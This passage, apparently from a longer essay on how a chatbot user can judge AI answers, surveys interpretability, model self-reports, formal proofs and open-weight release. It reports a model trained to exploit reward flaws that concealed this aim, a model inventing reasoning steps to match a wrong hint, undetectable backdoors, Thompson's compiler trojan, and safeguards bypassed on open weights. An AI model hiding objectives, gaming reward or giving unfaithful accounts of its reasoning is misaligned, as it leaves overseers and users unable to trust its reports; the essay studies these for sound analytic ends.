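Almost none of this work tests whether a chatbot's answers are true. The evaluators NPR describes examine dangerous abilities, undesirable behaviour such as lying, and companies' safety procedures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people, one at a time, with bad advice about painkillers would fall outside that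 definition.

The investigations still give Nora some evidence about the companies. She can learn from METR that OpenAI supplied more records when investigators asked for them, and that Anthropic disclosed less in its public report than in its private one. This helps her judge whether to believe an accuracy figure that either company publishes, but she can infer very little from it about what the figure would be.

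An auditor who could see users' real questions about medicines could find out much more by having pharmacists mark the chatbot's answers to a random sample of them. This would show how well the chatbot answers what people actually ask, which outsiders who write their own test questions can only guess. None of these laws requires such an audit, and patients might reasonably object to strangers reading their questions. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes customer data.

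## Full technical explanation: how a model adds two numbers

METR could read what OpenAI's agents wrote and did, but could not tell from the transcripts how the model had produced any of it. Fricker would want that explanation, since she thinks that knowing why a speaker said something is better evidence than knowing how often the speaker has been right. A listener might therefore demand that a developer explain how its model works. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic partly explained how one of the company's models does a very simple sum, 36 + 59.

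### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Nobody had programmed it to do arithmetic. It might have memorized the sum or picked up the method that children learn at school.

Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. A single neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. The researchers instead took these steps:

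1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", only a few hundred of which are active at a time. A feature often matches something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. For a particular question, they traced how the active features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer.
3. They discarded the features that contributed little, then grouped and labelled the rest by hand.
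4. They altered some of these groups in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as their diagram predicted.

Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 by two main routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

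An explanation of the mechanism can show where the method would go wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. It is then right whenever the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. Someone who understood this would know to watch for answers that are wrong by exactly ten.

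When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described the schoolbook method after using a different one. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and that it learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them.

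### Testing the diagram

The tracing describes the imitation network, which might work differently from the original, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The estimate was unchanged, but the last digit was now the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

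The model also used the table for last digits in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, for example, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which was 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A merely plausible explanation could easily have failed this test, so the result is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

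### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The imitation network reproduces the original imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also uses the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them.

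It is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Researchers have since automated some of this work. *ADAG* (2026), for example, describes software that traces the important neurons, groups them and writes descriptions of the groups in ordinary language. But in a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still find a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They think it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

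A model may not have one full explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists may study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to know. Similarly, a researcher who wants to detect deception may need a different breakdown from one who wants to predict mistakes. A law that only required developers to "explain the model" would therefore leave unclear what they had to explain.

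### Asking the model instead

Asking the model how it reached its answer would take much less work, if its reports were accurate. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight fairly small models could report on their own computation. He altered something inside a model while it was working, or left it alone, and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The score is the chance that an altered run gets a stronger "yes" than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored about 0.5007.

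A simple statistical test on the internal activity of two of the models still detected the change, with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly. The information was therefore present, and the failure occurred somewhere between the internal state and the words. Larger models may do better. In earlier work that Ferrara cites, a large model sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into its activity, and occasionally named the concept.

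Training can also improve self-reports even when it isn't designed to. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price, but training showed the model only which choices were right. The researchers then asked the model how much weight it had given each attribute and compared its reports with its choices. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

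| Stage of training | Choices match the hidden preferences | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before its reports accurately described how it was choosing. Results varied with model size, and two smaller models ended up producing reports that tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

An accurate report might still be a lucky guess. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for reports that come from the same internal process as the behaviour they describe. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and measured how far the same parts of a model mattered for both choosing and reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The result is promising because the test doesn't require anyone to understand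 the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't reliably tell whether a particular model is accurate, and nobody knows whether it would work outside this narrow setting.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) identifies as an open question whether models have any special access to their own workings or whether an outside model could describe those workings equally well. Asking a model to explain a decision may also change that decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

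All this gives Nora good reason not to rely on a chatbot's account of how it got an answer. She can still treat the account as an argument for the answer and check whether it holds. Claude didn't get its answer by carrying the 1, but that method does show that 36 + 59 is 95, and she can follow the steps to confirm it. She does need to check such arguments, though. When Anthropic researchers gave the model a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, they caught it working backwards from the hint and inventing steps that led there.

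### What Nora would learn from a perfect trace

Suppose the company behind Nora's chatbot overcame all these limits, traced every step that led to "Yes, you may take them together," and sent her the result.

Nora can't see the features herself, so the company's explanation of what they are and what they do is testimony. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, observe that explanations still require some trust that the developer has represented the system accurately, and that explanations can mislead people by accident or on purpose. Fricker's questions about competence and sincerity therefore come up again. Competence is a concern even if the company is honest, because researchers choose the labels and groupings themselves and simplify heavily. The explanation was supposed to give Nora a reason to trust the developer, but she already needs to trust the developer to accept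 it.

She also probably couldn't follow the explanation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), distinguishes explanations for ordinary people, such as telling a patient why she received a diagnosis, from explanations for theorists. Mechanistic interpretability mostly produces the second kind. Someone could translate it for Nora, but Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that this can fail even when both sides are honest, rational and keen to succeed. In their model, an explainer goes through her own concepts until she finds one the listener shares and can build on. If she has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of attempts in the simplest case is:

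*N*/(*K* + 1)

If the listener shares 99 of 1,000 concepts, it takes about ten attempts. If the listener shares only nine, it takes about 100, and both may sensibly give up before then, leaving the listener to rely on trust. Truong and colleagues also worry that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations. The addition study contains a small example, since most people would find the false story about carrying the 1 easier to accept than the true one about parallel routes.

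Having to rely on experts is not a serious objection in itself. If some experts understood how chatbots reach particular answers, Nora would benefit from their understanding only indirectly, but she would be in the ordinary position of a novice and could use Goldman's tests to decide whom to believe.

The more serious objection is that knowing how a model reached an answer does not show that the answer is true. Lindsey and colleagues traced a medical case in which a pregnant woman had high blood pressure and severe pain, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word did not appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fitted a rival diagnosis. Although this looks a lot like a doctor's reasoning, the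 researchers warn against concluding that people can trust medical answers without an expert. Better tools would not entirely remove the problem, because a trace can show that a model associates two things, but showing that the association is correct takes medical evidence. A model that learned from out-of-date leaflets might recall a wrong answer by the same mechanism that another model uses to recall a right one.

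Addition is a misleading example in this respect. We can tell that the two routes give correct sums because we already know how addition works. A pharmacologist who knew enough to check every step of the trace about Nora's medicines could probably have told her the answer without the trace.

A trace of active concepts might not show what the model represents as true. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, features for Nora's two medicines and for danger might be active whether a model represents the combination as dangerous or safe. Chalmers wants researchers to work towards "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. Comparing this log with the model's answers would come close to directly testing Fricker's sincerity condition. But thought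 logging is a long-term project, and a sincere model could still be wrong about painkillers.

### Experts who look inside for everyone

There is a good reply to most of this. Nora doesn't have to understand the explanation, because independent experts can test it and find hidden faults on behalf of everyone who uses the model. If they have access to the model's internals, they don't have to accept the developer's description either. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports one such check, in which outside researchers tried Anthropic's method on a mechanism they already understood.

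Examining a model's internals can also expose faults that questioning misses. Anthropic had deliberately trained one version of Claude to exploit known flaws in the automatic scores that developers use in training. One flaw was that poems scored higher when followed by a second poem about the task. The model was reluctant to admit this aim when asked. But Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing the flaws were active in every conversation with a user, and suppressing them cut the probability of the extra poem from about 48% to 12%.

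Another of their findings, about made-up answers, matters more to Nora. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it cannot answer, and features for familiar names switch this default off. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to switch it off even though the model has learned nothing else relevant, and its answer is then made up. If Nora's chatbot works similarly, it might recognize the names of both medicines without having learned anything about the combination. Pharmacists could then focus their tests on unusual pairs of well-known medicines. This partly answers Koskinen's worry that testers can only try what they think of, because seeing the mechanism gives them ideas about what to try.

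Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss whatever mattered most for safety. Suppose an expert thinks it 10% likely that a model has a certain hidden fault, and that her method never raises a false alarm. If it would find a real fault 25% of the time and finds nothing, the probability of a fault should fall only to:

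(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

With a method that finds 90% of faults, it would fall to 1.1%. For now, interpretability is better at giving listeners defeaters than positive reasons. Defeaters are still useful because, when experts discover one, the developer can repair the model before Nora asks it anything.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

People can check whether 36 + 59 is 95 by subtracting 36 from 95, without tracing a neural network. Some far harder answers also come in a form that they can check without knowing anything about the source.

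The clearest case is a formal proof, which sets out every step of an argument precisely enough for a computer program to verify. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly, so the user relies on it instead of the model.

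Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows this on a large scale. In 11 days, working largely by itself, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in a language called Lean. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, so nobody is likely to read it all. But the theorem takes only a line to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm that the Lean statement says this and let the checker verify the proof. Whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on her opinion of Anthropic or on how Claude found it.

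In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to software that people already use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Claude turned existing tests into exact mathematical statements and proved them, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

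A valid proof covers every case within its terms, so it can rule out errors that even a long run of successful tests could miss. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory. Ordinary tests had missed bugs like this for years.

### Proving the right statement

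The user still needs to know that the proof establishes the right property, since a library that provably never crashes may still give wrong results. As РБК-Украина explains, each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in the proof, and the project so far covers only certain simple programs in a simulated version of Linux. Claude also wrote the statements being proved, so somebody has to check that they capture what users care about. This is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it takes expertise, and most users will have to trust whoever does it.

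A proof also establishes nothing beyond its statement. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes ran a verified version of zlib, a data compression tool, on many unusual inputs and found a serious memory error. The error was in the software that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proof did not cover. Proofs therefore reduce what a user has to trust but do not eliminate it. People with no connection to the company that made the model can at least inspect what remains.

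Few everyday answers can be proved. A proof starts from definitions and assumptions, and reasoning from definitions cannot show how two medicines interact in the body. Researchers have to learn that from laboratories and patients. Most questions about history, travel or health also depend on evidence from the world. Tax is a mixed case because a program could verify that a sum follows from a formal version of the rules, but a person would have to judge whether that version matches the law and fits the taxpayer's circumstances.

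Looser checks are more widely available. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot writes, and a traveller can check a train time against the timetable. If Nora's chatbot quotes the leaflet that came with her prescription, she can look for the sentence there and, if she finds it, rely on the leaflet instead of the chatbot.

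## Open release: Thompson's compiler and today's open models

Nora can compare a quotation with her leaflet, but for most answers she would need someone to check the model for her. Open release is meant to let outsiders do this without the developer's permission. Programmers have long disagreed about how much anyone can learn by inspecting software that other people wrote. Much of that argument goes back to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system.

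### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numbers that the computer runs. To find out whether a program is safe, most people would read its source code. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that may not be enough.

A C compiler is usually written in C as well, so people use an existing compiler to build the next one. Thompson's trick exploits this:

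1. He adds an instruction to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts a secret way in.
2. He adds another instruction. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both instructions into the result.
3. He builds the compiler from this source code and installs it.
4. He deletes both instructions from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler has to use the installed one, which puts the instructions back. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim, who never noticed. Examining the machine code did not reveal the instructions, because the compiler had also rigged the tool used to examine it.

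Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Thompson added that such tricks are harder to find at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a chip. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. The argument for trusting AI developers is similar, since both rely on trust in the maker when inspection fails.

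### Rebuilding a program and comparing the results

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a way to detect Thompson's attack, which for years people had presumed nobody could counter. Suppose Ann wants to know whether her installed compiler matches its published source code. She gets another compiler, made by different people, and uses it to build that source code. The result should behave like an untampered version of her own compiler, though its machine code may look different. She then uses this result to build the same source code again. If her installed compiler has not been tampered with, the final product should match it bit for bit. If her installed compiler contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the other compiler contains the same trick.

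Ann still has to trust that nobody planted the same trick in two unrelated compilers, but that is much easier than trusting one group to be honest. A match also doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Even so, Wheeler's method makes Thompson's conclusion look too strong, because independent work can replace a good deal of trust in the authors. Whether it can do the same for AI depends on what the developer releases.

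### Open weights and fully open models

The closest equivalent to source code for an AI model is its training data and training code. Training turns these into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into machine code. A developer who releases only the weights has published something like the machine code. A fully open release adds the data, the training code and usually checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

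Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most capable open-weight model. It has about 2.8 trillion weights, and its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it, with some conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It is an upgrade of Kimi K3, for which Moonshot published a 47-page technical report. But NVIDIA lists the size of K3's training data, and the methods used to collect and label it, as undisclosed.

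Ai2, an American nonprofit, announced its newest fully open models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. The largest of the five Olmicro models has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi. The table shows what outsiders can do with each release.

| What an outsider can do | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model without the developer's involvement | Yes, on very large computers | Yes, on modest ones |
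| Examine and alter its internal activity | Yes | Yes |
| Search its training data | No | Yes |
| Check whether test questions were in that data | No | Yes |
| Compare checkpoints from its training | No | Yes, 1,707 of them |
| Repeat its training | No | Yes |

Repeating the training is the closest equivalent to Wheeler's test, and it is affordable for Olmicro. Ai2 says the main stage of training takes about a day on eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models) for the smallest model and about a week on 128 GPUs for the largest. If each GPU costs $5 an hour to rent, that stage would cost about $1,000 for the smallest model and $108,000 for the largest. The comparison would be less exact than Wheeler's, because tiny differences in the order of calculations usually give each training run slightly different weights. Researchers would therefore have to compare how the two models behave instead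 of checking that they match bit for bit.

Fully open releases are rare. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases by September. None included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that later that month the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a much larger fully open family of models with up to 375 billion weights.

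### What outsiders have found in Kimi

The most official check of Kimi is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested K3's ability to hack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

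The two bodies published these results four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they could have done the same with a closed model. But now that the weights are public, anyone with large enough computers can repeat the tests, whatever Moonshot thinks of the results.

The same results are weaker evidence about K3.1 Pro. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot gave it substantially more training after the initial stage, and the ChatGPT update of 2025 showed how much such changes can matter. Moonshot also says it removed hacking material from the training. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Outsiders can measure how well the released model hacks, but they cannot confirm what Moonshot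 removed because they have neither the data nor the other version.

Secrecy about the training data leaves another dispute open. Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of American models such as Claude Fable 5 (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). Searching the training data might settle the dispute, but examining the weights alone probably can't.

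### What outsiders have found in Olmo

Olmicro is only a few days old, and its models continue text rather than answer questions. Most published checks cover the larger related models, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 partly on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to help with harmful requests presented as fiction. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance (Ai2, 2026). They could then change those pairs and measure the effect.

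Goodfire's researchers also used the method to find changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, Olmo had become more willing to write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. This change is trivial, but it shows that researchers who have the training data can find out what it encourages without first guessing what might go wrong.

Finding suspicious examples does not always lead to a repair. In Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, researchers reduced harmful answers from Olmo 2 by removing or reversing the 30,000 most suspicious examples and repeating the stage of training that used them. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tried something similar with a simplified form of Olmo 3's training, but removing the suspect examples mostly failed to remove the unwanted behaviour. The exception was the model's tendency to refuse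 requests. The paper suggests that models learn many traits together as a persona, so the remaining examples still teach the unwanted trait. Outsiders could discover this only because the data was public. The result also means that Nora could not tell how the model behaves from a list of bad examples in its data.

Another study, more relevant to her question, shows how a model can present old information as current. A recent copy of the web still contains old pages, and the software that removes near-duplicates may keep an outdated version of a document. Ai2 explains that researchers can check which versions went into Olmo's training. A pharmacist could use the same records to find out whether a model like Olmo had learned from the current leaflet for Nora's medicine or from one the manufacturer had replaced.

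### Models built from other models

Even a fully open model may depend on closed models. Developers now use existing models to write, rewrite, select and grade training data. Arg min's *Open and Shut* points out that some of Olmo's mathematics data came from Qwen, whose training data is not public, and some of its reasoning examples came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which is entirely closed.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used AI agents to trace these connections through the public documents of four well-documented releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long, and hundreds of earlier models and datasets behind Olmo 3. The developers had not known about some of the dependencies. The true number is probably higher, because the agents could find only documented dependencies.

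They also found that Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 on data derived from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and then used IFEval to evaluate it. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed this kind of overlap. Ai2's openness made it look worse than companies that published less, which is a reason to consider how much outsiders could see when counting the faults they found in a model.

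Training on data from other models raises Thompson's problem again. Just as reading a compiler's source code does not reveal what an earlier compiler added when compiling it, reading Olmo's data may not reveal a tendency that an earlier model passed on through thousands of ordinary-looking examples. This possibility is not evidence that anyone has planted such a tendency in Olmo. Wheeler's reply suggests a partial check: generate the data again with an unrelated model, repeat the training and see which behaviours change. This would take more computing than running a compiler twice, and unrelated models may be hard to find because so many are trained on one another's output.

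### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Weights are much harder to read than source code, mainly because a single weight has no distinct function. A programmer can usually point to the line that checks a password and say what it does. A weight contributes slightly to a great many answers, and any one answer depends on a vast number of weights. Kimi has so many that a person reading one per second would need about 89,000 years to get through them. Researchers who study models' internals have identified some of the mechanisms, but far from all of them.

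Some planted behaviour may be impossible to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret kind of input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that nobody could feasibly discover by asking the model questions. For certain simple kinds of network, they also proved that even an expert with all the weights and training data could not feasibly tell the altered network from an honest one.

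These proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, and the stronger result does not cover language models. But they do rule out a general guarantee that enough inspection will always expose a dishonest developer. Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that in some settings people can remove a backdoor, or limit its harm, without being able to detect it.

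Less sophisticated hidden behaviour is easier to find, and access to the weights and training data helps. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to work out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in automatic scoring, like the model that added extra poems. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, but the data was useful as well as the weights, and an open-weight release supplies only the weights.

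Nora is more likely to encounter an ordinary mistake than a planted one. The theorem matters most to users whose model's developer might want to deceive them in particular circumstances.

### Which model is answering

Suppose experts have thoroughly tested Kimi, and Nora uses it through an app. She cannot tell whether the app runs the model they tested. The company behind the app might use a compressed version to save money, add a filter or hidden instructions, or send some questions to a cheaper model.

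These choices can greatly affect how a model behaves. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two ways of running K3. The first used Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning and a filter turned on. The second used the official weights on another company's service, without reasoning or a filter. Some of K3's behaviour differed several-fold between the two. Since several settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible, but it does show that a safety result for "Kimi K3" means little without a description of how the tester ran the model.

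Someone who downloads the weights can solve much of this problem. She can confirm that her file is identical to the published one, and it will stay the same until she replaces it. The pharmacists' test on 500 pairs of medicines would remain good evidence about her copy, provided she used the same settings. But few people can run Kimi themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. Mozilla described it as open, but said most people who have it can't run it.

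Open weights also let outsiders check companies that run the model for others, by putting the same questions to the service and to the genuine model. Suppose the genuine model gets 90% of a set of questions right and a cheaper substitute gets 85%. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, she needs about 250 questions to detect the substitute four times out of five. If the company uses the substitute for only one question in ten, the difference in accuracy shrinks to half a percentage point, and she needs about 23,000. A company that recognized the tester could avoid detection by using the genuine model to answer all her questions.

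Moonshot's licence gives users a little help in finding out which model a product runs. Metro Libre reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Smaller products don't have to, and users must still trust the company to display the right name. In principle, a chip could certify which file it had loaded, but users would then have to trust the chip's maker, and Thompson had already mentioned the microcode inside chips as a place to hide malicious code.

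### Whether more examiners give Nora better reasons

In *Has AI Gone Critical?* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, reports the view of Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, that no single company will solve AI safety behind closed doors. Tang also noted in a speech on archive.tw (2026) that many AI companies had signed a statement calling openness a possible path to safety. Goldman would tell a novice judging these claims to consider the interests of the people making them. NVIDIA's chief executive, who supported the statement, runs a company that sells the chips open models run on, and Hugging Face hosts the models.

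A developer that has released its weights cannot choose who examines the model, limit the examination to six days or veto the report. METR, which evaluates AI models, has faced each of these restrictions at one company or another. Examiners with different funding and methods can also catch one another's mistakes. If each examiner has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 65% with ten examiners and 88% with 20.

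That calculation assumes the examiners work independently. If all 20 run the same public test, their combined chance may be barely higher than the original 10%. Open release also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the model. The checks on Kimi and Olmo mostly concern hacking, harmful requests and the effects of training. Nora would gain much more from one group of pharmacists than from another dozen experts on hacking, but open release only lets the pharmacists begin without asking permission.

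If they did, her reasons would improve in the way a reductionist wants. She would still depend on testimony, but from people who had examined the model themselves and gained nothing from its success. She wouldn't need to believe anything Moonshot says about Kimi's accuracy.

### The costs of open release

An open release gives everyone the weights, including people who might misuse them. CAISI, the American testing body, warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts. The British institute describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000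 each, before users received the fixes.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released it openly. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT for everyone in about a day. A downloaded model doesn't change, which keeps a pharmacist's test of it valid but also preserves its faults. If Moonshot found a fault like ChatGPT's in Kimi, it could publish a corrected version, but people would go on using the copies they had.

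Open models help defenders as well. When Hugging Face was under attack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. This benefit doesn't cancel the risk, since a defender has to repair every weakness and an attacker needs only one. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material is a sensible compromise, but K3.1 Pro still hacks better than K3 did.

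These drawbacks matter to whether a developer should release a model, but they give Nora no reason to doubt an answer about a painkiller. She might reasonably accept weaker evidence about her chatbot in exchange for fewer attacks on hospitals' computers.

Her own answers would be worse with an open model, because open models are less capable, though the gap is now small. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the gap as the time between a closed model reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, and most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026 Kimi scored 337 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

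For a question about two common medicines, a lag of a few months probably matters less than a good independent test. Choosing a fully open model means giving up more. Ai2 built Olmicro for research, and with 2.7 billion weights it can hold far fewer facts about rare medicines than a model with 2.8 trillion. Suppose pharmacists had established that a small open model was right about 75% of such questions, and Nora had only rough grounds for thinking that a large closed one was right about 90% of them. She would still have better reason to believe the large model, even though she would know much more about the small one.
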